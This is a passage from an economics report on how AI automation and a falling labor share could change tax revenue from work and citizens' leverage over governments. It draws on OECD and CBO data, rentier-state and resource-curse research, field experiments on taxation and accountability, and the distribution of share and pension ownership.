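| Personal income tax | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Corporate income tax | 3.8 | 0 |
| Taxes on goods and services | 10.4 | 0, or 5.2 if half counts |
| Property and other taxes | 2.0 | 0 |
| Total | 33.7 | 15.0, or 20.2 |

Work therefore supplies about 45 percent of revenue if no consumption taxes are counted as taxes on work, and about 60 percent if half of them are. Adding all the income tax that self-employed people pay would raise either figure by less than three percentage points.

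The reason to count consumption taxes as taxes on work is that a nurse who spends all her wages pays VAT out of them. If she earns $100 and the VAT rate is 25 percent, she can buy $80 of goods, the same as if the government had taxed her wages at 20 percent. More generally, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) prove in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that a constant consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on labor income combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth. But a retired landlord pays VAT out of rent, and nobody records which income paid for which purchase. The half used in the table is therefore an assumption, and it is safer to calculate the figure with and without consumption taxes.

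The United States has no VAT and relies more on personal income tax, which brought in 40.0 percent of its tax revenue across all levels of government in 2023. Social security contributions brought in another 23.5 percent. In 15 of the 29 countries the OECD studied, between 60 and 80 percent of personal income tax came from employees' pay. If that range holds for the United States, taxes on work bring in between 48 and 56 percent of American tax revenue, before counting any consumption taxes.

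### What the headings hide

The American range is wide because "personal income tax" includes tax on dividends, capital gains, pensions and the profits of pass-through businesses, whose owners can often choose how to classify their income, as well as tax on wages. Personal income tax and social security contributions together make up 63.5 percent of American revenue, but treating all of that as tax on work would overstate work's share. The figure could rise in a stock market boom because investors were selling shares at a profit.

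Pay in shares blurs the line between income from work and income from capital, even after a careful split of tax revenue between the two. The OECD's method counts stock options as employees' pay, so rising share prices at AI companies can increase the recorded tax revenue from work, just as they can raise the labor share.

Tax reforms can abruptly change the share of personal income tax that comes from employees' pay. In the Netherlands, that share fell from 64.2 percent in 2022 to 56.0 percent in 2023. It fell because owners of small companies paid themselves extra profits ahead of a tax change in 2024, which swelled the self-employment category, and not because employers replaced workers. The figures are also published late. Belgium's figures for 2023, for example, came out only in September 2025.

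### Has the part from work fallen?

Personal income tax, social security contributions and payroll taxes together made up about 53 percent of the average OECD country's revenue in 2000 and 52 percent in 2023. The OECD calls the tax mix "remarkably stable". Corporate income tax rose from between 8 and 9 percent of revenue until 2003 to 11.9 percent in 2023. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* (2026) reports a larger rise across a wider group of 135 jurisdictions, from 12.3 percent of revenue in 2000 to 17.3 percent in 2023.

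Personal income tax shifted slightly toward capital income between 2011 and 2023. The share that came from employees' pay fell in 19 of the 29 countries, but tax on employees' pay grew relative to GDP in 18 of the 29. The share could fall while the tax grew because tax on capital income grew faster, from a much smaller base. Tax on capital income still averaged 0.5 percent of GDP in 2023.

Since then governments have relied more on taxing work. In 2024 personal income tax rose relative to GDP in 28 of the 36 countries with data, and social security contributions rose in 26. The OECD (2025) attributes the increase in income tax to governments raising effective tax rates on labor to meet spending pressures. In 2025, taxes took 35.1 percent of what it cost to employ an average single worker, the most since 2016, according to The Irish Times' *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries*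 (2026). This is a problem for a warning system because a government that needs money may raise taxes on wages first, so the share of revenue from work could hold steady or even rise while the labor share falls.

### American tax receipts during the AI boom

US federal data come out monthly and separate the taxes that employers withhold from pay, which makes them the fastest available proxy for revenue from work. These are the receipts for the first seven months of the last two fiscal years, in billions of dollars, from CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026). (The CBO is the Congressional Budget Office, which analyzes the budget for Congress.)

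| October to April | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income and payroll taxes withheld from pay | 2,154 | 2,228 | +3% |
| Other income and payroll taxes, minus refunds | 545 | 603 | +11% |
| Corporate income tax | 255 | 197 | −23% |
| Customs duties | 59 | 190 | +220% |
| Other | 97 | 102 | +5% |
| Total | 3,110 | 3,320 | +7% |

Withheld taxes fell from 69.3 to 67.1 percent of receipts, a large move for one year. But if customs duties are excluded from receipts, the share rose from 70.6 to 71.2 percent. CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for February 2026* (2026) noted that the government stopped collecting some tariffs in late February. It later had to pay refunds, which helped push the year's deficit to $1.99 trillion, according to Reuters' *US fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to $1.99 trillion* (2026). By the end of June, customs receipts for the fiscal year were only $55 billion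 higher than a year earlier, down from $130 billion at the end of April, which implies that refunds exceeded new collections in May and June.

Corporate tax receipts fell by $86 billion, or 24 percent, in the first nine months of the fiscal year, even though profits have grown fast during the AI boom, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). The boom may be part of the reason, because a 2025 tax law lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment such as servers in the year they start using it. Suppose a company earns $100 million before depreciation and buys $60 million of servers. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would pay 21 percent tax on $88 million that year, or $18.5 million. If it deducts everything at once, it pays tax on $40 million, or $8.4 million. Its later deductions will be smaller, so some of the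 revenue is only delayed, but a company that keeps increasing its investment can keep delaying it.

The evidence on capital gains is weaker. People pay tax on most gains directly, not through their employer, so it appears in the second row of the table. Receipts in that row were 42 percent higher in the first four months of the fiscal year than a year earlier, according to CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for January 2026* (2026). The two reviews together imply that receipts from February to April, when most Americans file their returns and receive refunds, were about 7 percent lower than a year earlier. Rising share prices probably explain some of the early increase. But the row also includes tax on business profits, and refunds can outweigh everything else in it, so we can't tell from it how much the government has gained from AI shares.

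### What a lower labor share does to revenue

OECD's *The taxation of labour vs capital income* shows that in most countries high earners pay less tax on dividends and gains from shares than on wages. So when income moves from labor to capital, governments usually collect a smaller share of it. If s is labor's share of income, t is the tax rate on labor income and k is the tax rate on capital income, revenue as a fraction of income is ts + k(1 − s).

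If a country taxes labor income at 28 percent and capital income at 15 percent, and labor's share of total income is 60 percent, the government collects 16.8 percent of total income from work and 6.0 percent from capital. Revenue is then 22.8 percent of total income, and about 74 percent of that revenue comes from work. If the labor share falls to 50 percent, revenue drops to 21.5 percent of total income, and about 65 percent of it comes from work. Total income would only have to grow by about 6 percent to make up the loss, so the government wouldn't necessarily be poorer.

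| Case | Labor share | Tax on labor and capital | Revenue, % of income | Part from work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 28% and 15% | 22.8 | 74% |
| Income shifts to capital | 50% | 28% and 15% | 21.5 | 65% |
| Government then raises tax on labor | 50% | 30.6% and 15% | 22.8 | 67% |
| Only the capital tax changes | 60% | 28% and 22.5% | 25.8 | 65% |

The second and fourth cases give the same 65 percent, although in the fourth nobody has automated anything. Holding both tax rates at their starting values would remove the effect of policy, but the part of revenue from work would then depend only on the labor share, which analysts might as well look at directly. The actual tax mix adds information about where the government gets its money, whatever the reason.

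The OECD has been fairly relaxed about automation's effect on public budgets. Its *Megatrends and the future of social protection* argues that automation has not yet caused a net loss of jobs, and that the productivity growth it brings can help pay for benefits. However, *Financing of Social Protection* (OECD, 2026) describes labor income as under pressure from shrinking working-age populations and "potentially labour-replacing technologies".

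Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, are less sure that growth will help. They model European Union countries, which tax labor more than capital and pay for health care and education out of taxes. In their main scenario, capital takes over another 5 percent of tasks in private business and 2.5 percent in public services. Output grows by 12 percent, and tax revenue grows by less. If public services expand as fast as people want, the deficit rises by nearly one percent of output, almost entirely because income has moved to capital. If the government keeps services unchanged, the deficit falls by 1.5 percent of output.

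In this model, automation strains the budget only if people expect to share in the growth through better services. Services could expand by 7.3 percent without adding to the deficit, but people would want them to expand by 11.3 percent. Countries that import their AI do worse. If foreigners own the additional capital, the deficit grows even when services stay fixed, because the country doesn't tax much of the new income.

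### Korinek and Lockwood on taxing an economy run by AI

Korinek and Lockwood look further ahead, to machines that can do essentially all paid work. They first ask how much a government could raise from labor if it chose the tax rate that brings in the most money. A higher rate takes more of each dollar but also leads people to work less. If α is capital's share of income and ε is the percentage by which people work more when their take-home pay rises by one percent, the most that labor taxes can raise is

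maximum revenue ÷ output = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

With ε at 0.5, the maximum revenue from taxing work is 46 percent of output when the labor share is 60 percent, 40 percent when it is 50 percent, and under 10 percent when it is 10 percent, and it approaches zero as the labor share does. But the maximum would not fall below the 15 percent of GDP that OECD countries now raise from work until the labor share fell to about 16 percent, and collecting that much would then take a tax rate of 93 percent. At ordinary tax rates, governments would lose revenue much sooner.

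As labor income shrinks, Korinek and Lockwood would shift taxes to consumption rather than to the ordinary return on capital, because taxing that return discourages saving and so slows growth. A constant consumption tax still falls on capital owners when they spend, but doesn't penalize them for waiting. Some economists disagree and favor taxing capital income even today. Korinek and Lockwood would use capital income taxes as a supplement where evasion limits consumption taxes. They would also tax rents, meaning returns above what investors need to make an investment worthwhile. They roughly estimate that a consumption tax replacing every existing US tax would need a rate of 37.5 percent.

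Consumption taxes work only while people do most of the consuming. In a second stage, AI systems use a growing part of the economy's resources for their own purposes, such as building more AI, and little of what they produce is sold to consumers in a way a government could tax. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxation at this stage to harvesting a forest, where cutting more today leaves less to grow. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax rate on the AI systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent by their estimate.

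Following this advice would make the tax mix harder to interpret. If a government replaced income tax with VAT as a precaution, its revenue from taxing work would fall sharply before any worker had lost leverage, at least if VAT weren't counted as a tax on work. Governments may also wait too long, in which case the mix would change only after the economy had. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, points out that earlier innovations, such as the modern income tax and VAT, came in response to large economic changes, sometimes belatedly.

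### The token tax

Korinek and Lockwood accept taxes on AI services in the first stage, provided they fall only on final consumers. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Lucas Irwin, Tung-Yu Wu and Fazl Barez propose such a tax. An AI company would add a percentage to what it charges for tokens and pass it to the government. The money would go to the country where the customer uses the AI, which matters because technology companies can shift their profits to places with low taxes.

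Enforcement is the harder part. Only the AI company sees everything its model generates, so it could misreport the number of tokens. The same content also takes a different number of tokens depending on the model and the language. Irwin and colleagues propose requiring cloud computing providers to check the count from outside. If that failed, the provider would apply a standard rate based on typical use, and as a last resort it would inspect the model's workings. Irwin and colleagues list models that people run on their own computers as an unsolved problem.

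The exemption for businesses avoids discouraging investment in AI, but it leaves a large gap in the tax. When an insurer replaces claims staff with AI, the government loses payroll and income tax and collects nothing on the insurer's tokens. Irwin and colleagues present the tax as a kind of robot tax, but a robot tax is supposed to stop the tax system from favoring machines over people, and a tax that exempts employers can't do that. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about taxing AI as capital, which becomes worthwhile in its model once people in cognitive jobs start to consider manual ones.

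The sums are also small for now. At the sales rate of the third quarter of 2026, a 10 percent tax on all of Anthropic's sales, including those to businesses and abroad, would raise about $6.8 billion a year. The US government collected $5.2 trillion in fiscal 2025, according to CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025), so the tax would add 0.13 percent to federal revenue. At first, the tax records might be more useful than the revenue, since they would show how much AI people use, and where, without relying on companies to publish it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, describes another proposal, in which AI companies would pay tax in shares, giving the public a stake in them.

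### Taxing capital and needing workers

A government that taxed AI profits heavily and gave the money to its citizens could leave them much better off than one that let its revenue shrink. It would also need their work less. In the table above, suppose a tenth of labor income disappeared because people stopped working, while profits held up. The government would lose 7.4 percent of its revenue at the start, but 6.5 percent after either the shift of income to capital or the higher capital tax. On this measure the protective policy costs workers as much leverage over the state as the automation does. (Whether governments actually treat people worse when they need them less is a separate question.)

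In today's economy, though, profits would also fall if people stopped working. A bakery whose bakers are on strike has no profit to tax, so governments depend on work for much of their corporate tax too. They depend on it far less where profits come from industries that need few workers. Norway raised 28.8 percent of its tax revenue from corporate income tax in 2023, much of it from oil and gas. A higher tax on bakeries and an oil boom could change the tax mix by the same amount, but only the oil boom would let the state fund itself without most of the country's workers.

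Aging also shifts taxation away from work. As people retire, they stop paying tax on wages and start paying it on pensions, which rose relative to GDP in 19 of the 28 countries with full data between 2011 and 2023. Pensioners lose one kind of leverage because they have no work to withhold, but AI does not cause this loss.

A better indicator would therefore track corporate tax by industry and compare it with employment. If a growing share of that tax came from companies with very few workers per dollar of profit, the state would be becoming less dependent on work, even if the overall mix of taxes had not changed. The indicator would have to include suppliers, for the same reason that revenue per employee is misleading for AI companies. It would also miss AI profits that companies book abroad or offset with deductions for new servers, and American corporate tax receipts suggest that these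 deductions could hide a lot of profit.

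## Do governments that need their people less also serve them less?

Governments that rely on oil income have often given their people less say, but the evidence is much stronger for dictatorships than for democracies. Since about 1980, oil income has helped authoritarian governments stay in power. It doesn't seem to have weakened existing democracies on average, although Brazilian towns became more corrupt when the central government sent them more money. Some oil states also spend lavishly on their citizens, so people can lose influence over a government without becoming poor.

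### The theory of the rentier state

A rentier state lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil rather than on taxes. Hossein Mahdavy gave the term its modern meaning in a 1970 essay on Iran. According to Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Mahdavy observed that such a government can expand without taxing its citizens, which leaves it freer to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Hazem Beblawi added, in a 1987 book he edited with Giacomo Luciani, that only a few people in a rentier state produce the income, while the majority only receive or spend it. Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) points out that this definition also covers many mineral exporters. It excludes countries that export crops, because farming needs many workers and the money goes to private producers.

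The other half of the theory is about states without such income. Charles Tilly and others argued that rulers in early modern Europe had to tax more of their subjects to pay for increasingly expensive wars, and that those subjects resisted until they got concessions such as a voice in government. Kulveit and colleagues cite Tilly's 1990 version to support the broader claim that states became more responsive because they needed taxes, workers and soldiers.

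Some historians and political scientists doubt that taxes work this way. Deborah Boucoyannis argues that early taxation relied on coercion more than the story of a bargain suggests. John Waterbury found little evidence that taxes in the Middle East had ever led people to demand that rulers account for their spending. Heavy taxes there caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but no pressure for democracy.

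Ross describes several ways oil could protect a dictatorship. The government can keep taxes low, so people have less reason to demand a say. It can buy support with jobs and favors, or spend more on its security forces. Oil-based growth may also fail to bring the social changes that usually precede democracy. Only the first depends on where the money comes from. A government with plenty of income tax revenue could also pay for favors and police, so a link between oil and dictatorship doesn't by itself show that needing people makes governments responsive.

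Writers on AI sometimes overstate how poor the citizens of rentier states are. Irwin and colleagues, who proposed the token tax, write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which the World Bank classes as high-income countries. Saudi citizens get free health care and schooling but can't vote out their rulers. Ross cites research arguing that Saudi spending programs helped reduce the pressure for democracy, as the theory would predict.

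### Does oil keep dictatorships in power?

Ross tested the theory with data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that countries relying more on oil exports were less democratic, both in the Middle East and elsewhere. Other minerals had a similar effect, but crops did not. This fits Beblawi's point about how few people produce the income.

Countries with oil may differ from others in ways that affect their politics, such as colonial history. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to account for these differences by following countries over time, with some data going back to 1800. In eight of the 53 countries they studied that relied on oil or minerals, democracy seemed to weaken as resource income grew. It seemed to strengthen in 19, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

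Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and objected that a country's own past is the wrong comparison. If oil countries rise from 20 to 30 on a 100-point democracy scale while other countries rise from 30 to 60, oil may have held the oil countries back even though each became more democratic. Similarly, after the mid-1970s, the average score of oil-reliant countries rose, but by less than that of other countries.

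Andersen and Ross also argued that oil could have had little effect on governments until those governments received most of the profit. Until the late 1960s, a handful of Western companies kept much of the profit. Then oil-producing countries renegotiated contracts and seized the companies' assets, mostly between 1973 and 1976. By one estimate they cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974.

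The political change came soon afterward. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic at more than twice the rate of those producing at least $100 of oil and gas per person a year. With the threshold at $500, their rate was five times as high. In Andersen and Ross's statistical models, the effect becomes clear around 1980 and is largest in the mid-1980s, so it took roughly five to ten years to appear.

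The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. In one model, an extra $2,600 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the effect starts after 1980, but by 4.7 points if it starts after 1984. Andersen and Ross think both figures are too low because the model mixes dictatorships with democracies. Other studies they cite find that oil makes dictatorships less likely to become democracies but has no average effect on existing democracies.

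Norway fits that finding. It was a stable democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and it remained one even though fuel exports were worth 13.5 percent of its GDP in 1995, slightly more than Ross's latest figure for Iran. Botswana, which relied more on non-fuel minerals than any other country in Ross's list, has held competitive elections since independence. But Norway kept taxing its people and needing their work, so it doesn't show what happens to a democracy that needs neither their taxes nor their work.

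Smith and Waldner doubt that the resource curse is general, even among dictatorships. They find it mostly in the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Several of these are tiny states that might not have survived as separate countries without oil, so they have no oil-free counterparts for comparison. When Smith and Waldner correct for this, the curse disappears. They also point out that Latin American oil producers became democratic, as did Mexico and Indonesia at the end of the twentieth century, and that oil may have helped some new democracies last.

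In a 2013 review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross still considered the evidence robust and concluded that petroleum makes authoritarian governments more durable and increases some kinds of corruption. The disagreement is partly about which countries to count. If the effect depends on a few Gulf monarchies, it is weak evidence of how the United States or France would change if AI profits funded their governments.

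### Do people demand more when they pay taxes?

*The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel 2020) used an experiment to test whether taxes themselves make people demand more from government, because countries differ in too many ways for cross-country data to settle the question. In 2016 the provincial government in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, began collecting property tax door to door. It randomly chose which of the city's 356 neighborhoods collectors would visit. In the rest, owners were still supposed to pay at the tax office. Collectors registered owners and asked them to pay on the spot. In the visited neighborhoods 11.6 percent of owners paid, compared with 0.1 percent in the others.

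Weigel then recorded who came to town hall meetings or submitted an evaluation of the government. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income. Participation was about 5 percentage points higher in the taxed neighborhoods, a 31 percent increase, which implies a rise from roughly 16 to 21 percent. Weigel measured participation an average of eight months after the tax collection, and the effect showed no sign of fading.

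People who had paid were no more likely to take part than people who hadn't, but being on the tax register did predict participation, especially for those who had not yet paid. Because the government was asking for money, residents had something to withhold. Most comments at the meetings asked for better services or a more inclusive government in exchange for paying in future. One resident complained about erosion in the neighborhood and asked, "so why should we pay?"

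The experiment measured what people demanded, not whether the government gave it to them. According to a summary from the ICTD, a research center on taxation and development, many residents were also facing the tax for the first time, so the result can't show how later rounds of collection would affect them. AI would bring the opposite change, in which long-standing taxpayers stop paying much tax, and people who have voted and complained all their lives might well keep doing both.

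*Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler 2013) compared taxes with windfalls more directly, in an experiment with 1,863 people in Blora, an Indonesian district that receives oil and gas money. One group paid a simulated tax and heard how much of the district's budget came from taxes, while the other paid nothing and heard how much came from windfalls. The tax group was about five percentage points more willing to monitor the budget and about six points more likely to send a postcard expressing dissatisfaction with the district's leader. But it was no more likely to take part in the postcard campaign overall, and when people learned how officials had spent the money, the windfall group cared just as much about misuse. Loomas and colleagues (2022) reran Paler's analysis with the original data and code and reproduced seven of the eight claims they checked.

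*Oil and aid revenue produce equal demands for accountability as taxes* (de la Cuesta et al., 2019) found no difference in a larger test, which ran identical experiments on representative samples of people in Ghana and Uganda. Roughly half took some action to monitor the money, whether it came from taxes, oil or foreign aid. Members of parliament also expected the same pressure whatever the source. One possible reason is that much of the tax there is VAT, which people pay without noticing. Another is that people already felt all public money was theirs.

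Taxes therefore seem to mobilize people most when they are new and collected door to door. The results from Ghana and Uganda are encouraging for a country that would tax AI companies, because its citizens might watch that money as closely as their own. But watching the money doesn't give them leverage. People in Kananga could refuse to pay the property tax, an option that citizens living on a share of AI profits wouldn't have.

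### Do windfalls make officials worse?

Brazil offers evidence on how officials behave in a democracy. The central government gives towns money based on population, and the amount jumps at certain population thresholds. *The Political Resource Curse* (Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues, 2013) compared towns just above a threshold with similar towns just below it, using random government audits to measure how corrupt their mayors were.

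The 2012 version of the study by Brollo and colleagues gives these effects for a town that receives 10 percent more money:

| Outcome | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Audit finds any corruption, broadly defined | +4.7 |
| Audit finds severe corruption | +7.3 |
| Mayor wins reelection | +4.0 |
| Share of challengers with a degree | −2.7 |

They explain these results with a model in which voters can see public services but not theft. Let τ be the town's budget, r the amount the mayor steals and θ the mayor's competence. The services voters receive are

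g = θ(τ − r)

Suppose the budget is $100,000, voters expect the mayor to steal $10,000, and a mayor of average competence steals $19,000. Voters get services worth $81,000 instead of the $90,000 they expected, so they judge the mayor to be 10 percent less competent than average. If the budget is $190,000 and the mayor steals the same $19,000, voters get $171,000 instead of $180,000, and the mayor seems only 5 percent less competent. The same theft loses the mayor fewer votes, so mayors steal more. Politics then becomes more attractive to people who want to steal, and weaker challengers make the mayor even more likely to stay in office.

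This is good evidence that windfalls can make elected officials behave worse, but weaker evidence that the mayors behaved worse because they needed residents less. In the model, the size of the budget causes the problem, so a town that raised the extra money from its own taxpayers would have the same problem, unless paying made them more watchful.

More corruption also doesn't necessarily mean worse services. Brollo and colleagues cite research by Stephan Litschig on the same transfers in the 1980s, which found that towns that received more money spent more on schools and that literacy improved. Another study they cite found that oil discoveries led Brazilian towns to spend more on public services but improved the quality of those services little or not at all. In Indonesia, *Resource Windfalls and Local Government Behavior* compares neighboring districts and finds that those with a resource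 windfall spent more without lowering local taxes. This doesn't fit the theory's prediction that governments with other income tax their people less.

### Soldiers, workers and rights

Britain's 1918 election law is one of the clearest cases in which a government's need for soldiers shaped voting rights. It gave the vote to almost all men over 21, and men who had served in the First World War could vote from 19. Parliament took the vote away from many conscientious objectors for five years. The law also gave the vote to many women, but only from age 30, which left out most of the young women who had worked in munitions factories.

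Other cases fit less well. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, in peacetime. Black Americans fought in both world wars, but Southern states kept most of their Black residents from voting until the 1960s. Stalin's Soviet Union needed enormous numbers of workers and soldiers but gave them no say in how they were governed. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that European elites extended the vote mainly to prevent revolution. If so, the elites needed obedience, which people could withhold whether or not they had jobs.

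Kulveit and colleagues think states invested in education partly because they needed skilled workers, and they cite Agustina Paglayan's work. But Paglayan has argued that governments often expanded primary schooling after internal conflict to teach children to obey. AI that could do skilled work would remove the first motive for public schools but might leave the second.

Being needed can also make people less free. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, which made workers scarce. In England, Parliament tried to hold down wages and stop laborers from leaving their employers, but it largely failed, and serfdom gradually died out. In much of eastern Europe, landlords later bound peasants more tightly to the land. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that landowners gain most from serfdom or slavery where land is plentiful and labor scarce,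 because free workers could leave and farm for themselves. Whether landowners can impose either system depends on whether the government backs them.

Industrial Britain had a milder form of the same thing. Until 1875, employers could have workers prosecuted for leaving before their contracts ended. Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman found that prosecutions increased when demand for labor rose, when workers had the most to gain from leaving.

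In both cases employers badly needed workers, but the law kept workers from withholding their labor. We can't predict from the labor share, or from any other measure of how much employers need people, whether a labor shortage will lead to concessions or to forced labor. A government with capable AI would have less reason to make concessions to workers, but also less reason to force anyone to work.

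### Rights that outlast the need for people

Rights can outlast the need that helped produce them. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from the young men it no longer needed as soldiers, though both still needed them as workers and taxpayers. Once most people can vote, a politician who proposes to take that right away has to win over the people who would lose it. This may be why oil does less harm to established democracies than to countries that are not yet democratic.

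Children are another difficulty for the theory. They can't vote and, in rich countries, do little paid work, yet the law protects them much better than it did when many of them worked in mines and mills. Governments may protect children because they need future workers, but that doesn't explain why rich democracies have also improved their treatment of people whose disabilities will keep them from ever working, compared with a century ago. Pensioners can't strike, but they vote in large numbers and have often defended their benefits successfully.

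These groups show that people can have rights without economic leverage of their own, at least while most of those around them have it. We have no example of a modern state that kept treating its people well when it needed hardly any of them.

### How much is AI income like oil income?

Oil and AI can both produce a lot of income with few workers, but they differ in ways that affect politics:

| | Oil | AI |
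|---|---|---|
| Who receives the profit first | Mostly governments since the 1970s | Mostly private companies |
| Whether the source can move | The oil field stays put | Companies can move profits easily and data centers slowly |
| Effect on other work | Leaves most jobs for people | Could replace people in most jobs |
| Effect on police and armies | Pays for more of them | Could replace some of them |

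Oil began to protect dictatorships only after governments had taken control of the profits. So far, governments collect much less from AI companies than from taxes on work. If AI follows the same pattern as oil, the rentier effect would begin when taxes on AI, or government-owned shares in AI companies, paid for a large part of the budget.

Governments could still bargain over taxes, but with different taxpayers. Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien argued in 1985 that governments have most reason to make concessions to people whose assets can move. A government that relied on a few AI companies might have to listen to them for the same reason that kings once listened to merchants. An oil company has less of this power because it can't move the oil field.

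AI could also remove a limit that oil never did, because even rich rentier states needed oil workers and soldiers who would obey. In this respect the history of oil may understate the danger. In late 1978, striking oil workers halted most of Iran's oil exports, and the shah fled in January 1979. Smith and Waldner quote the sociologist Theda Skocpol, who attributed the revolution partly to the fact that oil had let the shah rule without an alliance with any independent social class. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human police and soldiers can refuse orders, and that a government using AI for surveillance and force would depend on them less.

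The delay of five to ten years after the oil nationalizations is only a rough guide to how fast AI might affect politics. AI's effect would also be harder to detect. Andersen and Ross could detect oil's effect because dictatorships without oil were becoming democratic at the same time. If most countries start receiving AI income within a few years of each other, there may be no similar group without it. Researchers could still compare regions or towns that receive different amounts of money, as Brollo and colleagues did in Brazil, and look for more corruption and weaker challengers while elections continue as usual.

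## What leverage remains in ownership, spending and bargaining?

People who earned little from work could still own shares and spend money, and those with jobs could strike or quit. In the United States, ownership gives most people little income and almost no control, and most households fund their spending with wages. Strikes and resignations show how much employers need people more directly than the labor share does, though both tend to fall in recessions. In 2026, economists argued over what the falling labor share means, often without separating who receives income from who could withhold something.

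### Who owns the companies?

The richest 1 percent of American households held 32.5 percent of household wealth in the second quarter of 2026, the highest share since the Federal Reserve's series began in 1989 (Beren, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*, 2026). The next 9 percent held 36.4 percent, the 40 percent below them 28.8 percent, and the bottom half 2.3 percent. In July, Barr put the top tenth's share at 59 percent, which looks like a slip for 69. Stocks are more concentrated than other wealth. International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026) reports that the top 1 percent held 50.9 percent of stocks and mutual funds and the bottom half 0.6 percent.

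These figures are rougher than they look. The Fed extrapolates them from a 2022 survey of households, according to the June version of its *Distributional Financial Accounts* page. Data published that month put the bottom half's share of stocks and mutual funds at 1.1 percent, according to FRED's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). That share is unlikely to have almost halved in three months, so the later figure of 0.6 percent is probably a revision. The economist Eric Zwick also warns, in Osmonbekov (2026), *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*, that the Fed assumes every group owns the same mix of stocks. Its data therefore can't show which groups own the AI companies.

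Wealth shares also follow asset prices. The bottom half's share of wealth fell from 4.1 percent in 1992 to less than 1 percent after the housing crash, because most of what they own is mortgaged homes. At the end of 2025, stocks made up a record 33 percent of household wealth, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). In a stock market boom, the top 1 percent's share can reach a record even if employers need people as much as ever.

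Income from capital is a better guide to who would gain if AI moved income away from work. The economist Justin Wolfers gives Treasury Department estimates of who receives it in his newsletter, Platypus Economics. The last column of the table uses them to estimate how each group's income would change if one percent of national income, about $300 billion a year, moved from labor to capital and each group kept its present share of both.

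| American families | Share of labor income | Share of capital income | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | about 10% | over 50% | at least +$120 billion |
| Next 9% | about 30% | under 30% | about zero |
| Other 90% | about 60% | about 20% | −$120 billion |

On these estimates, even prosperous professionals would only break even, and the top 1 percent would receive everything the other 90 percent lost.

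### Does a pension give its members any control?

Pensions are spread much more widely than stocks. The top 0.1 percent hold 1.6 percent of the entitlements in traditional pension plans, which promise a set income in retirement (FRED's *Share of Defined Benefit Pension Entitlements Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026)). The rest of the top 1 percent hold another 5.0 percent (FRED's *Share of Defined Benefit Pension Entitlements Held by the 99th to 99.9th* (2026)), and the bottom 99 percent hold more than 93 percent.

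But a member of such a plan owns a promise of future payments, and the plan's trustees decide how to vote the shares that back it. Members sometimes choose trustees, as at CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, where they elect six of the 13 board members. US law requires trustees of private plans to look after members' financial interests as future pensioners, which may conflict with their interests as workers. If replacing staff with AI raises a company's profits, pension funds that hold its shares have a reason to approve of the change.

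Workers with a retirement account such as a 401(k) bear the investment risk, but they usually hold funds whose managers cast the shareholder votes. Some large managers now let investors choose a voting policy, though one person's votes hardly matter. Someone with $200,000 in a fund that has 7 percent of its money in one company owns $14,000 of that company, or about one part in 290 million if the company is worth $4 trillion. Even a large pension fund may be powerless where founders hold special shares with extra votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta.

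Shareholders also have little to withhold. When a pension fund sells its shares, somebody else buys them, and the company loses no money unless it was planning to issue more. Investors have leverage mainly over companies that still need to raise money, so Edhan and Hellman's "breakaway" point, where automation can finance itself, matters for owners as well as workers.

### Does consumption show whom producers serve?

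If producers increasingly served AI companies instead of people, household consumption should shrink as a share of GDP, which also includes investment, government purchases, and exports minus imports. In the US, that share has been about two-thirds for the past two decades.

Whether AI investment lowers the consumption share depends on where companies buy their equipment. In an economy with a GDP of $100, of which households consume $68, an extra $3 of company spending on data centers built by domestic firms with domestic parts raises GDP to $103 and lowers the consumption share to 66 percent. If companies spend the $3 on imported servers instead, neither figure changes. Net US imports of large computers have grown by about $400 billion a year since 2023. If American factories had produced those machines in addition to their other output, the consumption share would be about 0.8 points lower.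 The consumption share therefore fails to reflect much of the AI boom in the United States, and would reflect more of it in a country that makes the servers.

If household consumption fell as a share of GDP, producers could still be serving people, since companies may be building data centers to sell services to consumers later. Households in China consume only about 40 percent of GDP, yet Chinese industry has depended on enormous numbers of workers. A fall would be more worrying if it lasted for many years and most of what AI produced went into building more AI, as in the second stage of Korinek and Lockwood's model.

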